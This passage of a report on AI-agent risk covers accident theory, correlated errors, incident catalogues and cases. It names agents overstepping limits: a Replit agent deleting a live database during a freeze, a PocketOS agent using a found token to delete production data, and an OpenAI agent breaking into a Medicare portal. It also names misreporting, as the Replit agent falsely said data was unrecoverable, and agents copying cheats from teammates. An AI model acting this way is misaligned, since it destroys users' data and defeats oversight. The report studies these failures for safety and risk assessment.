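Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, judged that AI was already complex but still loosely coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected it to become more tightly coupled, as nuclear plants are, and agents that use tools and pass work to each other have since moved it in that direction. They also added two factors to Perrow's, availability and incompleteness. Very few organisations can build a reactor, but almost anyone can run a model, so accidents can start in many more places. Models are incomplete in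 that they work only up to some level of accuracy and may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling by making a person confirm each important action. This helps only as long as the person reads what they are confirming. Bianchi and colleagues also say Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow did not see it that way.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) put much less weight on surprise. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters, but organisations failed to act because of money, haste or a dislike of bad news. For example, an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bond holdings. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later.

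This account fits Robodebt much better than Perrow's does. But Kroll and colleagues keep one of Perrow's main points, that parts which each work as intended can still make an unsafe system. A model's good test results therefore do not show that an office using it is safe. Their view also makes forecasting harder, because an insurer can look up an agent's payment limit but cannot easily find out whether a clerk would dare to tell the finance director that the agent should be switched off.

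### What agents change

Agents are fast, and Bianchi and colleagues point out that if a person and a model have the same error rate, the faster one makes more errors in the same time. If a fault goes unnoticed for three hours, an agent that matches 40 invoices an hour will have handled 120, compared with 36 for a clerk. Knight's software made its 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

Many copies of an agent can also share one flaw. Copies of the same model tend to fail on the same cases, as GPT-5 often did in METR's repeated tests, so their errors vary less than those of clerks at different companies. Ordinary software already has this problem. Kroll and colleagues cite a faulty update to a security program that disrupted transport, financial markets and other services around the world in July 2024. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows,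 but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

Agents that act on one another's output add the kind of interaction Perrow worried about. In the accounts office, an agent that pays suppliers could work as intended and still send money to a thief because another agent had accepted a forged letter.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes larger examples. In an electricity market, trading agents that respond to each other might all move in the same direction and make prices unstable, or might keep prices high without agreeing to. In social welfare, interacting agents might give people an implicit social score. These scenarios show how such failures could happen, but not how often they will. Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied cheats from their teammates, are more direct evidence that bad behaviour can spread between agents, though only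 in a test setting.

### A thousand errors, or one error copied a thousand times

Shared flaws matter even when they don't change the average loss. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent to change one large supplier's bank details every year. If each change has a 1% chance of going wrong and each error costs $200,000, the expected loss across all the companies is $2 million a year.

If the errors are independent, about ten of the 1,000 companies will have one each year. If they all come from a single flaw in a shared model, and that flaw has a 1% chance of appearing in any year, either no company has an error that year or all of them do.

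| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $2 million | $2 million |
| Loss in most years | $1.4 million to $2.6 million | Nothing |
| Chance of losing $4 million or more | About 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of losing $200 million | Practically zero (0.01^1000) | 1% |

The shared flaw reaches the financial threshold for a disaster once a century on average, and independent errors never will. Real cases lie somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two companies' errors, n the number of companies and p the chance of an error, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

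√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]).

With no correlation, this is about 3 errors, or $0.6 million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 10 errors, or $2.1 million, because there are so many pairs of companies. With complete correlation it is about 100 errors, or $20 million.

Each company has a 1% chance of losing $200,000 with or without a shared flaw, so its decision about delegating the task should be the same either way. The difference matters to a regulator and to an insurer covering all 1,000 companies, but past records will not help them much. With a shared flaw, there is a 90% chance of ten years in a row without an error at any company, which would look like proof that the agent was safe.

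Sharing a model also has an advantage, because a software supplier can fix every copy with one correction, whereas a thousand clerks with a bad habit have to be corrected one by one. A shared flaw may do less harm than independent errors if somebody finds it early and can stop every copy quickly. Knight's staff had too little time to do this, and Robodebt's officials did not do it despite having plenty of time.

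Small errors may take the longest to notice. Suppose the kitchen equipment company's agent wrongly treats freight charges as mistakes and deducts $40 from each of 6,000 supplier invoices a year. The suppliers lose $240,000, but few will argue over $40, and a clerk who gets a complaint will probably just pay the difference. If 1,000 similar companies use the same agent, suppliers lose $240 million a year, even though the task seemed the safest to delegate. The agent's vendor could spot the pattern if its customers passed on suppliers' complaints and it grouped them by cause. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a similar system for welfare, to bring tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues to the attention of senior officials.

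## What do the records of agent failures show?

The Knight Capital and Robodebt failures both involved older kinds of automation. The evidence on AI agents comes mainly from two catalogues of reported failures and a few incidents that the people involved have described at length. These sources are useful for learning how agents cause harm, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

### The Agent Incident Registry

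*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and press reports, and merged duplicates among the 602 candidates they found. Each record has a source they could retrieve and a supporting quotation. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels. The researchers work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

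The registry lists actual harm separately from demonstrations that harm was possible. In 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. No customer is known to have been harmed, so the registry classes this as a demonstration.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
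| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw reported by its finder | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures with no attacker matter most for delegation. But the registry's breakdowns imply that 44 of them involved physical machines that did not use generative AI. In only 38 cases was the harmful action taken by a generative AI system itself, and 34 of those did real harm. People seldom publish mistakes that had no consequences, so these figures do not show that about 90% of agents' mistakes do damage.

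#### Harm and autonomy

A generative system acted in 336 of the records, and Kumar and colleagues also sorted these 336 by how independently the system was working. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records for approval-gated systems, which ask a person before a consequential step, and in 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. This roughly sevenfold difference does not by itself show how much removing the approval step increases the likelihood of harm.

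Kumar and colleagues warn against this, because the two groups contain different kinds of record.

| Records with real harm | Approval-gated | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and failures in use | 2 of 2 | 30 of 33 |
| Reported flaws and demonstrations | 0 of 23 | 2 of 26 |
| All | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The two groups look much alike within each kind of record. The overall gap arises because nearly all the approval-gated records are reported flaws or demonstrations, which hardly ever involve real harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of records, the shares were 41% and 45%. They don't trust these figures either, because the first depends heavily on one or two records.

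A catalogue of incidents will miss most of an approval step's successes, because there is usually no incident to report when a person refuses a dangerous request. This evidence therefore doesn't show that approval steps are useless.

### Twelve ways to fail

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, started with 3,754 records of AI incidents from two public repositories. They picked out 950 that seemed to involve agents and kept 695 in which a system in real use had failed in its dealings with people. They coded autonomy as low if a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and as high if the system took the lead. They coded 453 incidents as low-autonomy and 242 as high-autonomy. Many of the low-autonomy incidents involved chatbots, which the definition of an agent used here would exclude.

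From these incidents they derived 12 failure modes. One incident can involve several.

| When | Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | People don't know it is an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 |
| | People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| | People can't see what it is doing | 19 | 19 |
| | People can't easily pause or restrict it | 45 | 36 |
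| | It does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| After an error | Nobody notices in time | 114 | 38 |
| | People notice but have no time to act | 6 | 54 |
| | Attempts to stop it or take over fail | 25 | 17 |
| | Nobody can properly repair the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Over long use | Its behaviour drifts | 43 | 13 |
| | Old permissions carry over to new work | 16 | 28 |
| | People come to depend on it | 49 | 5 |

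All 12 failure modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but they take different forms. A chatbot's error is typically an answer that somebody can still reject, whereas a more autonomous agent's error may already have changed a file or an account. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result partly reflects their method, because they built the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents.

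The main finding from the records of agent failures is that an agent's configuration largely determines what people can see, stop and undo, as several cases show. Configuration includes the agent's level of autonomy, whether a person is involved before the consequential step, and whether anyone can reverse its effect.

- One user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing, until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had gone.
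- A director at Meta told an agent to stop deleting her email, but the commands from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer, it had deleted more than 200 messages.
- Google's Antigravity agent, clearing the stored files of a single project, deleted a whole section of a disk with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

The same models could have done less damage if the software had listed the files before deleting them, obeyed the stop command or moved deleted files to the recycle bin. In a milder case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had been unable to make purchases, it could only have returned a list.

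This reading of the cases is convincing, but nobody tested it by running the same model on the same task in two configurations and comparing the damage. Wang and colleagues recommend that experiment as the next step. The tests of coding agents described earlier come closer to it, but they compared different products.

### Four cases in detail

#### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, had spent nine days building a web app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the live database during his freeze on changes. According to a press report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, the task was to build a front end, the part that users see, for a database of business contacts. Fortune (2025) reported that the deleted database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

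The freeze was only an instruction. According to Lemkin's own site, SaaStr, Replit's apps at the time used one database for both testing and live data, so an agent that could edit test records could also delete real ones. Replit then separated test data from live data, and its documentation now describes an agent that can read live data but cannot change it.

The agent wrote to Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. It also wrote that it had panicked. Such explanations are weak evidence of why an agent acted, since a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not it is the real one.

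#### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The outage described earlier began when engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let Kiro fix a bug in a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources and summarised by The Decoder.

Amazon blames user error and misconfigured access, not AI. It says the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

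Both sides therefore agree that the access was too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but presumably few engineers would do that to fix a bug. The two accounts of the approval process are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues say Kiro bypassed an existing two-person sign-off, while Amazon lists mandatory peer review among the safeguards it added afterwards. In both accounts, Kiro could delete the environment without a second person's approval.

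#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes a failure of the company's coding agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On April 24, the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system. It found that some login details did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.

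To delete the storage volume, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

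Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Crane confirmed the recovery on April 27.

Railway and Crane disagree about whether a token with narrower powers was available. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the company had not made it obvious which one to choose. Crane says that every token had full powers. They agree that customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but that the agent sent its command by another route, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

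#### The Medicare portal, June 2026

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

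Nobody had given the agent access to the portal's non-public files, but it found a flaw that let it send commands to the server without a password. It used the flaw to read parts of program files and settings, list other files and create a small test file. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records or deleted anything. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

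OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later.

### Non-routine work or too much access?

Most of these four well-known failures came from routine work, which is the opposite of what we would expect if routine work were safe to delegate and non-routine work were not.

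| Case | Perrow's cell for the task | Missing limit | Did anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Engineering | A barrier between the agent and live data | Yes, the data came back |
| Kiro | Engineering | A narrower role, or a second person's approval | The service returned after 13 hours |
| PocketOS | Routine, until the login details failed to match | A narrower token, or a delay before deletion | The data came back within three days, but not the lost weekend |
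| Medicare portal | Engineering, or non-routine if the question was very open | A block on sending commands to outside systems | OpenAI reported no deletions, but nobody can undo the reading of files |

The placements are debatable, especially the last one, but none of the tasks required the action that caused the harm. In three cases the agent could destroy something it had no reason to touch for its task, and in the fourth it broke in. Ordinary tasks combined with excessive access explain these cases better than non-routine work does. Wang and colleagues' counts also support this explanation. At high autonomy, the most common failure was doing more than the user asked, which accounted for 91 of 242 incidents. But that category is broad, and an agent can do more than it was asked without having too much access.

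The explanation also relies on hindsight, because an agent's permission to delete databases will always look excessive after it has deleted one. Many other agents presumably have equally broad permissions and have deleted nothing, but no catalogue lists them.

Narrower access would not have prevented some of the failures in Wang and colleagues' collection, because the agents made mistakes with access that their jobs required. A Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks needed the power to set prices, but customers persuaded it to give away goods and cut prices to zero until the business went broke. The company Lovable's coding agent, whose job included writing a login check, wrote it backwards, so that it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went out with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

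Bad judgement also leaves less evidence than a deleted database. If an agent concedes too much to the failing supplier of heating elements, the kitchen equipment company pays a higher price for years and probably never files a report. The recorded cases are therefore better evidence of how a failure becomes serious than of which tasks agents get wrong most often.

In the accounts office, the nearest equivalent to the PocketOS case would be an agent that, while tracing the $14,300 discrepancy, finds a banking password in an old email and uses it to pay the difference. The limits suggested earlier let the agent only read records for this task, but that would not be enough if one of the records contained a working password.

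### What the records cannot show

Neither catalogue counts the tasks that agents completed without trouble, so neither can give a failure rate. Suppose agents carry out a million engineering tasks and cause 30 reported incidents, and carry out 10,000 non-routine tasks and cause three. Engineering would account for 30 of the 33 incidents, even though the non-routine tasks led to incidents ten times as often. The real numbers of tasks are unknown, but engineering tasks probably far outnumber non-routine ones, since nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering.

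The records also depend on who chooses to disclose a failure. The public learned about the Replit and PocketOS cases because the customers posted about them, and about the Medicare portal because OpenAI searched its own logs and reported what it found. Unnamed employees disclosed the Kiro case and also described a second outage involving an AI tool, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false". Fortune (2026) relays reports that an internal Amazon document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents until someone removed the reference before a meeting. An accounts office that pays the wrong supplier has good reason to correct the mistake without publicising it.

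A few prolific publishers can also distort the totals. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' study of autonomy, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Without that site, the share with real harm rises from 24% to 31%. Both catalogues also rely largely on English-language sources. They overlap because the registry drew on incident databases too, so adding their totals together would count some incidents twice. Tallies by interested parties are even weaker evidence. Crane's post, for example, lists several other failures by Cursor that an investigator could follow up, but the list doesn't show how often Cursor fails.

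Records of agent failures often lack the information most useful for a forecast. None of the registry's 487 records has usable data on which tools the agent could use, and for 390 of them the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked. The registry also has too little data on reversibility to analyse. Wang and colleagues found that their two repositories do not record how many actions the agent took after the last human input or whether there was a checkpoint.

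A single well-documented case can still improve a company's tests. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker. An agent could pass them all and still do what Cursor did at PocketOS. The accounts office could test for that by leaving a fake banking password in a copy of its records, giving the agent a discrepancy to trace, and checking whether it tries the password.

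The office can also count its own successful runs, which are missing from the public catalogues. If the agent handles 5,000 invoices in three months without a serious failure, its true rate of serious failure is probably below one in 1,700. At 20,000 invoices a year, that could still mean up to 12 serious failures.

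## Which sectors are likely to see disasters first?

None of the agent failures described so far meets this report's definition of a disaster, so there are no past disasters to extrapolate from. The ranking of sectors below is the report's own, based on reasoning about what makes a disaster likely, and another careful person could order the sectors differently.

### Five factors and a ranking

The ranking uses five factors, each scored from 1 to 3, where 3 is the most dangerous.

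- Growth in authority is how fast organisations are letting agents act instead of only advise.
- Loss per error is how much harm one serious mistake can do.
- Time to notice is how long an error usually goes on before somebody spots it.
- Coupling is how quickly and how far an error spreads to other systems.
- Weak defences means a lack of protections such as licensing, duplicate checks and compensation.

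| Sector | Authority | Loss | Time | Coupling | Weak defences | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT operations | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 54 |
| Finance and payments | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 36 |
| Health care | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| Public benefits and tax | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| Customer service | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Energy and transport | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
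| Law | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Adding the scores gives the same order as multiplying them, apart from ties, though it is not obvious which method is better. Health care and public benefits tie under both methods, and health care is ranked higher because its agents have more authority. The top two sectors are only one point apart, so a slightly different judgement about either would make them equal.

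A sector here means the kind of task the agent was doing, not the victim's industry. If an agent misconfigures an airline's network, the failure counts under IT operations. This rule partly explains why IT comes first, because every industry has computers that need maintaining.

| Place | Sector | Chance that the first disaster happens here | Confidence in the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software and IT operations | 40% | Moderate |
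| 2 | Finance and payments | 20% | Moderate |
| 3 | Health care | 15% | Low |
| 4 | Public benefits and tax | 8% | Low |
| 5 | Customer service | 7% | Low |
| 6 | Energy and transport | 5% | Low |
| 7 | Law | 1% | High |

The percentages assume that a disaster happens in some sector by the end of 2028, and the remaining 4% covers sectors not listed. They are judgements informed by the scores, not calculated from them. High confidence means that any change to a sector's rank would be a surprise, moderate confidence means that the rank could easily be wrong by one place, and low confidence means that it could be wrong by two or more.

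### The evidence for each sector

#### Software and IT operations

Agents already have more authority here than anywhere else, as the Replit, Kiro and PocketOS cases showed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes another failure, in which an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season.

Those losses fell on one company or a few, but a fault in a shared service can affect millions of people. In November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, went down for nearly a day and left 450 million users without their inboxes, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). Microsoft blamed two bugs in its network software, one of which had gone undetected for three months. Nobody has blamed an agent, but if one had caused the outage, an average loss of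 44 cents per user would have made it a $200 million disaster.

The most plausible path to a disaster is a hurried software patch. AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, so companies have to install far more patches. Deutscher reports that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, connected the November outages to this increase. An obvious response is to let agents write and install the patches as well. An agent could then send a faulty patch to a service that banks and hospitals depend on, and the fault could spread before anyone reversed the patch.

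A disaster could also start at the help desk. In July 2025 Clorox sued its IT contractor, Cognizant, for $380 million, alleging that help-desk staff had given a hacker passwords without checking who was calling. Cognizant disputes this. Requests to reset a password carry the same risk of forgery as requests to change a supplier's bank details. Companies are likely to let agents handle password resets, and a single forged request could be enough to cause a disaster.

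#### Finance and payments

Financial firms were using agents for fraud detection and customer service by June 2026, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that major banks also use agents in payment workflows.

The recorded failures in finance were small or had causes other than AI agents. In March 2025 an attacker got into the control panel of AIXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent, and made it transfer out about $100,000. In a much larger near miss involving people, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024, as the Financial Times revealed the following year. Two employees missed the mistake, but a third noticed it 90 minutes later. The bank reversed it within hours, and no money left the bank.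 Finance scores best for defences because it has checks like these, along with payment limits, capital reserves and rules on compensating customers.

The most likely disaster may come from one of the defences. Suppose a bank with 10 million customers lets an agent freeze accounts that look fraudulent, and a faulty update makes it freeze 0.5% of them on a Friday evening. If staff cannot release the accounts until Monday, 50,000 people will be unable to pay for anything for more than 24 hours, assuming they have no other account. That meets the threshold even if nobody loses money. Such a freeze could also stop the kitchen equipment company from paying all 400 of its suppliers, however well its own agent worked.

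#### Health care

In January 2026, Utah let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Even if they find no harmful mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 1.2%. Doctronic's list excludes some of the riskiest drugs, and most mistaken renewals would do little harm, but a review of this size cannot rule out rare deaths.

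An AI error can affect a patient even after a member of staff has noticed it. In London in 2025, an AI tool's summary of a patient's records wrongly stated that he had diabetes, and he was invited to a diabetic screening. Fortune reported that a member of staff had noticed the mistakes but accidentally saved the uncorrected version.

Health care has a low score for coupling because doctors usually treat one patient at a time, and a mistake with one does not spread to the next. The danger is a flaw that many clinics share. If their agents all overlooked the same drug interaction, ten patients could die in ten different towns. Doctors might attribute each death to the patient's illness, so more than a year could pass before anyone recognised the disaster. The first disaster to happen may therefore not be the first that the public hears about, and the percentages above refer to the first to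 happen.

#### Public benefits and tax

Public agencies have so far given AI agents little authority. In late 2025 the US tax agency, the IRS, was introducing Salesforce's agents to assist staff in its legal, appeals and taxpayer advocate offices. Putri and Syahrina distinguish systems that suggest a decision from systems that carry it out unless an official intervenes. The risk will rise sharply when agencies move from the first kind to the second, because an overworked official who does nothing will then be approving every case.

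Britain had a smaller version of Robodebt in 2025, again with no AI agent involved. The tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country for good. Many had only been on holiday. The Guardian and the Northern Irish news site The Detail reported that the records often lacked the return journey, and that HMRC had dropped a cross-check against payroll data that would have shown parents still working in Britain.

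Child benefit for one child is about £1,350 a year, so stopping it for all these families for a year would have cost them about £32 million, roughly a fifth of the financial threshold. To reach the threshold, an agency would have to make a mistake five times as large or leave it uncorrected for five years. Robodebt shows that this can happen. But such losses build up slowly, and agencies have hardly started delegating decisions to agents, so this sector is unlikely to have the first disaster.

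#### Customer service

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had helped the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Agents in customer service increasingly issue refunds and change accounts as well as answer questions.

Mistakes by AI customer-support agents usually do little harm, and the customer notices them. In April 2025, the support agent at the coding company Cursor wrongly told users that a subscription covered only one device. Some users cancelled, others complained online, and the company corrected the answer within days.

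The sector is most exposed through the access its agents need. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, a chat agent for sales and support, and used them to copy customer data from more than 700 organisations. The agent's actions did not cause the theft, so even a much larger theft of this kind might not count as an AI disaster. A theft in which attackers tricked an agent into handing over the same data would count if the losses reached $200 million.

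#### Energy and transport

Power companies use AI cautiously. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of software that analyses equipment outage reports for staff but does not control the grid.

Transport companies have gone further, if a driverless taxi counts as an agent. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered hundreds of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote employee. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were late, cars blocked junctions and Waymo suspended the service. This limit suits a single car in an unclear situation, but it worked badly for a whole fleet. Nobody was hurt. Since a taxi carries only a few people, a disaster would require either one flaw that caused many crashes or a blocked road that emergency services needed.

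Air traffic is more tightly coupled. Deutscher reports that in November 2026 a router problem at one Federal Aviation Administration site in Arkansas disrupted radar and communications and led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. At an average of about $16,700 per flight, the cancellations would cost $200 million. If an agent maintaining the router had caused the failure, it would count under IT operations. A disaster would count under this sector if it came from an agent operating the equipment, such as one that misjudges how much power a region needs and switches off the wrong lines.

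#### Law

Law firms have bought agents too. In August 2025 Thomson Reuters launched a version of its CoCounsel product that plans and carries out multi-step legal research. Failures are common, and lawyers mostly catch them. The researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued several hundred court cases with AI-invented material by the end of 2025. In one of them, a retired judge assisting a California court found the authorities cited in a brief persuasive until he looked them up and discovered that some did not exist. He ordered the two firms involved to pay about $31,000.

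The lawyer who signs the brief, the other side's lawyers and the judge can each catch an invented precedent, and one that they all miss normally harms only one client. A legal disaster would come from one agent putting a defective clause into thousands of contracts, with nobody testing the clause in court for years. That could eventually be very expensive, but probably not by 2028.

### A routine question with a deadline

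A score for a whole sector leaves out some differences between its tasks. For example, telling people where and when to vote is routine in every sense used so far. The answers are public, anybody can check them, and one wrong answer does very little harm, but nobody can repair the error after election day.

Chatbots handled questions about voting logistics badly before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes an October test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14% of answers to such questions were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got similar results on the website.

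Other tests found different rates, partly because they counted different things. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the disinformation research group ISD, rated 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but only 12% as likely to seriously mislead a voter. GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Muse Spark also twice gave the wrong date for election day. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides found basic errors at rates of up to 48%.

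Suppose 100,000 people in one state ask a chatbot how to vote, 12% get a misleading answer, and one in 20 of those fail to vote because of it. That is 600 lost votes, slightly more than the 537-vote margin that decided Florida and the American presidency in 2000. This example involves chatbots rather than agents and would not be a disaster by the definition used here, but it shows a weakness in the time factor, because taking a week to notice an error matters far more for a wrong polling date than for an overcharged invoice.

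The best defence is to have the model look up answers instead of relying on memory. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now draws registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles them with election officials.

### The first disaster and the worst one

Energy and transport ranks only sixth among the sectors likely to have the first disaster, but it is the most likely to have the worst one. A failure in no other sector on the list could so easily cut off water, heating, hospitals and payments at the same time. A winter storm in February 2021 shows the possible scale. Much of Texas lost power for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The grid operator later said the system had been less than five minutes from a total collapse that could have lasted weeks.

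The two rankings differ because authority matters most for the first disaster, while loss and coupling matter most for the worst. A power company that waits until 2032 to let agents switch equipment will probably avoid the first disaster, but its grid will be just as tightly coupled then. Confidence in where power grids rank for the worst disaster is moderate when measured by deaths but low when measured by money, because a failure that stopped payments across several countries might well cost more than a blackout.

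### How regulators and insurers see it

#### Financial regulators

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, worries more about attacks than about agents' mistakes. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned about risks from the most advanced AI. According to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, Bailey put cyber risk first and asked firms to prepare for several firms to fail at once, or for technology they share to fail. This supports high coupling scores for both finance and IT, though for a different reason.

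The Financial Stability Board (2026) also changed its advice on managing agents after proposing 12 sound practices in a June draft. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the final version in October dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" because agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals unexpectedly. The board now asks firms to decide in advance which risks should make an agent stop for human approval. This counts somewhat against the proposal to manage agents as officials, although fixed limits and approvals are also a large part of that proposal.

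#### Health safety bodies

ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026, followed by the sudden loss of access to electronic systems. ECRI is concerned about patients and staff relying on tools not approved for medical use. The ranking above gives this risk little weight because chatbots only advise. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance that encourages hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially. Reports from enough hospitals might reveal a shared flaw before it killed ten people.

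#### Insurers

Insurers have started to withdraw cover for AI losses. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described them as preparing to exclude these losses. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked theirs.

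John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said that broadly excluding AI from insurance policies could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no common standard, where policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputes over claims. If the accounts office's agent sent $200,000 to an impostor, the company might have to argue with its insurers about whether any of its policies covered the loss.

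The exclusions are weak evidence about which sector is most dangerous, since general liability policies cover nearly every kind of business. They are better evidence that insurers fear shared flaws. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not for one AI provider's mistake that led to thousands of losses at once. The risk of one flaw being copied across 1,000 companies points to IT and finance as the most likely sectors for a disaster.

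#### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" uses, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list matches the ranking quite poorly.

| Sector | What Annex III covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | Safety components of critical digital infrastructure | Most coding and maintenance |
| Finance | Credit scoring; pricing of life and health insurance | Payments; fraud detection, by an explicit exception |
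| Health care | Emergency calls and triage | Most office work; medical devices come under separate product rules |
| Public benefits and tax | Eligibility for benefits and services | Most tax administration |
| Customer service | Nothing specific | Nearly all of it |
| Energy and transport | Safety components for road traffic, electricity, gas, heating and water | Office work |
| Law | Tools that help judges research and apply the law | Tools for private lawyers |

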